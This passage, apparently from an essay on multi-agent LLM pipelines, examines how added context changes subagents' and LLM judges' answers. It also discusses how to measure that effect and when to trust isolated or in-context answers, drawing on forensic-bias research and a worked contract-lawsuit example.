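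They reported failure rates but not whether the answer to each transaction stayed the same. The conversation also differed from the note in both length and content. A smaller experiment with the same model isolated the effect of length by adding only irrelevant text. The model answered 100 arithmetic problems twice each, with up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose in the prompt. It got the number wrong in 5.5% of responses without the prose and 6.0% with the most prose, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

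But the instructions also asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 responses. A pipeline that checked only for the final line would have recorded all 51 as failures, though the extra text had hardly affected the arithmetic.

### Inherited conclusions

Other material in an agent's context can also change its answer, even when the agent has the evidence it needs and understands its task. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) studies systems in which a subagent inherits its parent's entire conversation, which may include a conclusion the parent has since replaced. The subagent may act on the old conclusion even though its evidence contains the right answer. In Hu's experiments, some of the smaller models did worse when they inherited the whole conversation.

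In the lawsuit, the orchestrator might write early on that the parts were late, and then find the email that moved the deadline. A subagent given both the early claim and the email might still treat the parts as late. In that case, it would judge worse with the full context than a subagent given only the email and the delivery note.

### How to measure context invariance

A direct test would keep the subquestion and the evidence the same and change only whether the model is shown the parent question, the larger question that the subquestion helps to settle. Suppose the subquestion is "Did the parts arrive after 5 March?" and the brief contains every record that bears on the date. The model would answer many times from the brief alone and many times from the same brief with one added sentence, "The court must decide whether the supplier owes damages." The researcher would repeat this for many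 lawsuits in which the date is known.

The added sentence must not contain evidence. "The court must decide who pays for the late delivery" would suggest that the parts were late, which might make a sensible agent more confident. Any extra sentence could also affect the answer slightly, so some runs should include a sentence of the same length about an unrelated case.

The researcher also has to allow for random variation between runs. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p from the brief alone and p′ when it also sees the parent question. If it answers once in each condition, the two answers differ with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). But two answers from the brief alone also differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two given with the parent question differ with probability 2p′(1 − p′). Subtracting the average of these two figures from the first leaves (p − p′)².

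For instance, if a model answers yes to a subquestion 70% of the time without the parent question and 40% of the time with it, an answer from each condition will differ 54% of the time. But two answers will also differ 42% of the time when both are given without the parent question, and 48% of the time when both are given with it. A researcher who ran each condition once and reported that context reversed 54% of answers would be describing mostly random variation. The parent question still has a large effect, because it lowers the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points.

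Answers with and without context have to be compared question by question, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports 2,945 trials in which models had answered correctly. Offering the models a tool they did not need made 1,056 of these answers wrong. In one case, a model had correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, but once it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding an earlier exchange that involved the tool then corrected 410 answers and spoiled 232 others, so 642 answers changed but the number of correct ones rose by only 178. Whether a model judges a request acceptable can also depend on how much of the full context it is given.

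If the parent question changes the answers, the researcher can vary the brief to find out why. If the difference disappears when the brief defines "arrive" as reaching the buyer's warehouse, the model was probably interpreting the word differently with and without the parent question. If it disappears when the brief states a standard of proof, the model was applying different standards. Asking for a credence as well as a verdict helps to distinguish these two explanations from a change in how the model assesses the facts.

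A later round could measure the effect of missing evidence, which the parent question alone can't show, by removing documents from the brief or adding the rest of the file. The researcher knows the correct dates, so they can also check whether each change made the answers better or worse.

When the answer is a single word, a researcher may not need repeated runs. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" before it produces either. The model sees a question, an answer the researchers chose for it, and a second question about the same thing, such as chess. The researchers then change the first answer from yes to no and compare the odds of a yes to the second question. The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the odds must come from that answer. This would be a good way to study the shared method, in which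 the model can see each earlier subanswer when it answers the next subquestion. It is less suitable for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning varies from run to run.

### Criteria judged alone and together

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the study closest to this design, tests models that grade other models' responses. It compares a grader's verdict on one criterion when it sees only that criterion with its verdict when it sees the whole list. The grader has the full conversation both times, so missing evidence can't explain a difference between the verdicts. However, the study withholds the other criteria, which correspond to the other subquestions, rather than a parent question.

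These are the percentages of criteria that got the same verdict both ways:

| Grader | Medical conversations (met or not met) | Scientific answers (0 to 4) | General instructions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 71.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 77.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% |

Repeating an evaluation with a different random seed changed at most 2% of verdicts, far fewer than the other criteria did. The other criteria changed about 11% of the verdicts that the largest grader, Qwen3-32B, gave on medical conversations. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, so only 36% of conversations got the same verdict on every criterion.

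The repeated runs may make the effect of context seem clearer than it is. In the main evaluations, the graders always chose the most probable next token. If they also did so in the repeated runs, those runs would have been nearly identical anyway, and in that case even a trivial change to the prompt could change more verdicts than a repeated run does. Reordering the same criteria also changed some verdicts, so part of the difference probably comes from a criterion's position in the list rather than the content of the other criteria. The graders were fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

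One reason to have graders judge each criterion separately is the halo effect seen in human raters, in which a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. Partly for this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tests newer models, has them judge one criterion at a time in its main runs.

The rubric interference study also shows that training can make a model less sensitive to context. The model first graded a response on all the criteria together. A slowly updated copy of the model then processed each part of that evaluation with only the relevant criterion in context, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For Qwen3-8B, agreement on scientific answers rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on medical conversations, where agreement went from 88.7% to 88.1%. Because the method trains a model to match isolated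 verdicts, it would also teach the model to repeat any mistakes it makes in isolation.

A designer can also hide the other questions for only part of the process. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) studies models that answer several questions about the same visual material. Earlier questions can help the model identify what matters in the material, but other questions can interfere when it answers. The method therefore lets the model read all the questions together, then hides the wording of the others while it answers each one. This doesn't fully isolate the answers, because each question has already affected how the model read the later ones, and the model still has access to its previous answers.

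## Which answer should count when the two differ

In the rubric interference study, showing the largest grader the other criteria changed about 11% of its verdicts on medical conversations. That figure doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. A researcher who has the correct answers can count the errors made with and without context, but courts and pipelines in ordinary use have no such answers to check against. Whoever runs a pipeline has to choose between the two answers by asking why they differ.

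### Four reasons for a difference

If the answers differ because the agent understood the question differently with and without context, the one that fits the rule for deriving the conclusion should count. This is usually the in-context answer. For example, an agent that has read the contract can correctly interpret "everyone" as all four directors, and the conclusion depends on whether all four agreed.

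Judge 2 is an exception, because here the isolated answer fits the doctrine better. When validity was also on the agenda, Judge 2's doubts about the contract ruled out a breach. But the doctrine already requires a separate vote on whether there was a contract, so using the in-context answer would count those doubts twice. They would count in the vote on validity, which Judge 2 loses, and again in the vote on breach, which would change from two to one for a breach to two to one against.

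If the agent lacked evidence, the in-context answer is on average the better estimate of the truth, but it can be worse in a particular case. With the gauge that may have jammed, a second "yes" lowers the agent's credence that the first batch is sound from 0.83 to 0.75, which is less accurate if the batch is sound. But averaged over everything the second reading might show, the squared difference between the agent's credence and the truth (1 for sound, 0 for unsound) falls from 0.139 with one reading to 0.125 with two. This assumes the agent weighs evidence correctly, and the small model that kept ledgers did worse with the whole conversation than with a short note.

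If the answers differ because the agent applied a different standard, which one should count depends on who has the authority to set the standard. A factory manager may want an agent to be surer that a batch is faulty when stopping production would be expensive. But in most civil cases a court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, even if the loser might go bankrupt. The agent that was 70% confident about the late parts but answered no to spare the supplier applied a standard the court had not chosen. A pipeline can avoid this problem by collecting credences and letting the orchestrator apply the right threshold once.

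If irrelevant context swayed the agent, the isolated answer is better, but people can disagree about what is irrelevant. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time. A detective might reasonably consider that history, but it doesn't change the ridges on either print the examiner compares. Relevance therefore depends on the task as well as the case. Dror would generally let people see relevant information even if it could bias them, but he allows an exception when it is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing.

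### Rejecting a premise because of where it leads

Suppose a judge decides that a contract is valid and that the supplier breached it. She then notices that these two findings together make the supplier liable, which she finds hard to believe. May she go back and reject one of them?

Mathematicians reason from a conclusion back to its premises whenever they derive a contradiction from an assumption and conclude that the assumption is false. If the conclusion is merely improbable, the same reasoning makes the assumption less likely. The insurer's refusal to fund the lawsuit was evidence against liability, and it lowered the credence in each premise from 0.70 to 0.47. A judge who read the insurer's letter and stayed at 0.70 would be ignoring evidence about the contract only because it reached her through the conclusion. An agent that sees only its brief can't make this correction, which is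 a reason to prefer the in-context answer.

The inference works only if the doubt about the conclusion rests on something other than the answer to the subquestion. Suppose the judge thinks the supplier isn't liable only because she first read the smudged delivery date as 4 March, before the deadline. If she then treats the lack of liability as evidence for 4 March, her reasoning is circular. Some of the coherence shift in the Quest case may have been circular in this way, since the students based their verdicts on the same points that they later rated differently.

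An unwelcome conclusion can be a reason to doubt a rule, but it is not evidence about the facts. If the doctrine seemed to make a supplier liable for a delay that the buyer had caused, the judges might fairly suspect that they had misstated the doctrine. But they would have no reason to think that the parts came on time just because a verdict would ruin the supplier.

One objection to rejecting premises in this way is that a court uses them to explain its decision. Suppose the court tells the buyer that he lost because there was no valid contract. If the judges rejected the contract only because liability seemed implausible, they have given him no reason beyond whatever made it seem so. He could prove on appeal that the manager had authority to sign and still not have answered the court's real reason. Judging each premise on its own evidence may also show members of a group that their first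 impression of the case was wrong, and they lose this check if they adjust each premise to fit that impression.

This objection holds when the answer will be used as a premise for the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the isolated credence is closer to the truth. If the buyer's bank only wants to know whether the contract is valid, the best answer is 0.47. If an assembler will combine the answer with the delivery records and the insurer's letter, 0.70 is the better input, because the assembler will account for the letter later.

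### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose both agents have already allowed for everything, including the letter, and each reports 0.47. An assembler that doesn't know this could go wrong in two ways:

| What the assembler does | Credence in liability |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the original credences, 0.70 × 0.70, then applies the letter once | 0.10 |
| Multiplies the revised credences, 0.47 × 0.47 | 0.22 |
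| Multiplies the revised credences, then applies the letter again | 0.03 |

Only the first figure is correct. The second ignores the connection that the letter creates between the premises. The assembler might notice that 0.22 is high for a claim the insurer refused to fund, and correct it by multiplying the odds against liability by nine. This gives 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.78 × 9), or 0.03, which is less than a third of the right answer. The error came from reporting the revised credences without the original ones.

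Dror describes the same mistake in criminal cases. A DNA examiner learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this influences how the examiner interprets the sample. The court then unknowingly counts the identification twice, once from the eyewitness and once through the examiner's conclusion. For example, suppose the odds that the suspect was at the scene start at 1 to 40. The identification is 4 times as probable if he was there as if he wasn't, and the DNA result, independently of the identification, is 10 times as probable. Together they bring the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. But if the examiner has already factored in the identification and reports that the DNA result is 40 times as probable, the court will multiply the starting odds by both 4 and 40 and reach 4 to 1, or 80%.

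Dror's remedy is compartmentalisation. People who work on one line of evidence should not see unrelated findings from the others, and the police and then the prosecution should put the findings together. Dror would extend this to judges by having a different judge rule on admissibility, because a judge who excludes a piece of evidence has already seen it and can't decide to forget it.

Checking an answer raises the same problem. In April 2024, a court in Oregon barred the prosecution from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions beforehand. A pipeline that has one agent review another's work should get the reviewer's own answer before revealing the first agent's.

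### Recording the isolated answer first

A pipeline can also collect both answers, as long as it collects them in the right order. Some forensic scientists recommend doing this with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes how it works for fingerprints:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print, and records its distinctive features.
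2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner may change the first analysis, within limits, but must document every change.

An examiner who saw the suspect's print first might look for its features in the smudged print from the scene. Dror illustrates the effect of order with a row containing an "A", a symbol that could be a "B" or a "13", and a "14". People who start from the left tend to read the middle symbol as "B", while people who start from the right often read it as "13".

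An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of expert work. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing, and a pathologist examines the body before hearing about the circumstances of the death. Under this procedure, a fingerprint examiner never sees the suspect's criminal record, but does see the suspect's print later because the examiner needs it.

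There is better evidence for the problem than for this solution. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, cite research in which people made different decisions when they saw the same information in a different order. This shows that order affects decisions, but not that the recommended order produces more correct answers. The FBI paid more attention to working in a linear order after its error over the Madrid bombings, partly because official investigators had blamed circular reasoning. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, promoted a worksheet that helps laboratories follow the expanded procedure. At the time, Quigley-McBride, one of the worksheet's developers, was still inviting laboratories to join the initial testing and report how effective it was.

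In a pipeline, the breach agent would first answer from its brief and give a credence. It would then read the whole file, answer again and name whatever changed its answer or credence. If it cited the email about the later delivery date, the orchestrator could add that email to the brief. If it could cite only the fact that the buyer is a family firm, the orchestrator should keep the first answer.

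The agent's explanation might be wrong, since people, at least, are often unaware of their own biases, and Dror warns that willpower can't remove those biases. The orchestrator can check the explanation by giving a fresh copy of the same model the original brief plus the email, and nothing else from the file. If the new copy also changes its answer, the email is probably enough to explain the change. A laboratory can't do this with a human examiner who has read the whole file, because the examiner can't go back to having read only part of it.

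An agent that has already given an answer may stick with it, so its second answer may differ from the one it would have given with the whole file from the start. The orchestrator can check this by giving the whole file to another copy that hasn't answered yet.

### Letting the agent ask

Dividing the problem saves much less work if the whole file is reread for every subquestion. Letting an agent ask for the context it needs takes less reading. For example, an agent that asks "Who counts as everyone?" can get the clause about the four directors without the rest of the contract. The orchestrator should send the clause without explaining why the answer matters, or the agent will learn which answer helps the supplier.

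This works only if agents ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on office tasks with missing information, 100 sessions each, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. Newer models may ask more. They shouldn't necessarily ask every time, because the collection these tasks come from also includes tasks where the missing information does no harm.

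Telling agents to ask for missing information might help. *LHAW* (2026), which built that collection, tells agents that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, that the task may be missing critical information, and that they should ask the user for it, but leaves them to decide whether anything is missing. However, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found prompting insufficient. Models that weren't prompted to ask often settled on one reading of an unclear question and gave a confident wrong answer, while prompted models either asked for clarification on every question or asked so vaguely that the reply didn't supply what was missing.

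Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to ask the user questions. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the training credits the question according to how the two estimates compare. This comes close to measuring how much an answer depends on a particular piece of context. Although smaller, the trained model did better than the strongest existing method they tested on three sets of questions. The training needs questions with known answers, so a pipeline designer would again have to start from finished cases.

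Asking more questions doesn't always help. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates what an agent could gain from asking by comparing its runs with runs of the same system that had complete information. The possible gain depends on how often the agent asks and how much complete information would have improved the runs in which it asked. An agent that asks in half its runs could gain 5 points on average if complete information would add 10 points in those runs, while one that asks in a fifth of its runs could gain 8 if it would add 40.

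Some designs therefore try to make agents ask about the right things. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 incomplete software tasks to find which kinds of information contributed most to success, and used the results to train a module that asks questions before the work begins. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks only when it expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. The paper's example is a tool call that fails because a detail is missing. That failure warns the agent about the missing detail, but an agent answering a subquestion such as "Did everyone agree?" gets no such warning when context is missing.

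Requests are less useful against bias, because an agent that sympathises with the buyer is unlikely to ask for less information. Recording the isolated answer first works better, because it doesn't rely on the agent noticing its own bias.

### Voting again after seeing the result

Neither procedure settles what to do when the group's answers to the premises conflict with its view of the conclusion. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure for such conflicts. The group votes on each proposition as it comes up and checks whether the new verdict is consistent with the earlier ones. If it isn't, the group treats the votes as provisional, works out which verdicts conflict, and decides together which to give up.

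The three judges in the contract case would run into the conflict when they voted on liability. They could resolve it by accepting liability or by withdrawing the finding on either the contract or the breach. No judge would have to change their own opinion, because the court could adopt "no breach" as its position even if Judges 1 and 2 still thought there was a breach.

List and Pettit offer the procedure as an account of how a group can reason, without experimental evidence on whether the revised verdicts are more accurate. The procedure also gives dishonest members an advantage. Judge 2, who wants the defendant to win, would have had to guess in the first round whether a false vote on breach could change the outcome, but after the straw votes Judge 2 knows that it could.

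In a pipeline, the second round can also overcorrect. Suppose two yes answers imply liability, but the insurer's letter makes liability unlikely. The orchestrator notices the conflict and sends each agent the whole file. Each agent's credence falls to 0.47, so both change their answers to no, and the pipeline concludes that there was no contract and no breach. The supplier is probably not liable, but the chance that both premises are false is only 16%, while the chance that exactly one is false is 74%. The orchestrator should therefore ask about combinations of answers instead of asking each agent to reconsider alone. Even then, it couldn't identify the false premise in this case, because "valid contract, no breach" and "no valid contract, breach" are equally likely. The court could defend a verdict of not liable without being able to tell the next business whether the document is binding.

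### Whether this is still a premise-based procedure

One answer is that a group that revises its verdicts on the premises is still using a premise-based procedure, because its conclusion follows from its final verdicts. The defendant can read those verdicts and contest them. A careful reasoner also reconsiders her premises when they lead to an unbelievable conclusion, and nobody says she has stopped reasoning from premises. On this view, the straw votes are part of the group's deliberation, and only the last vote on each premise belongs to the procedure.

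The other answer is that the group no longer judges each premise separately. Its verdict on breach now depends on what members think about liability, which violates proposition-wise independence even for the premises. Dietrich's theorem in favour of majority voting on premises therefore doesn't apply. Hartmann and Sprenger's proof doesn't apply either, for the same reason as with coherence shifts. If the judges always revise whichever premise conflicts with the majority's view of liability, the outcome for the defendant will be the same as under the conclusion-based procedure, and the court's findings on contract and breach will only be after-the-fact explanations.

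The second answer is right about a group that always revises in this direction. Whether it is right about a particular court depends on what the court does when the votes conflict. If its members sometimes accept a conclusion most of them first rejected, because they can find no fault in the premises, the premises still affect the outcome. If the court withdraws a premise because of evidence such as the insurer's letter, it has a reason it can state and the losing side can dispute. If a court published its straw votes along with its final ones, outsiders could see how often each of these happened.
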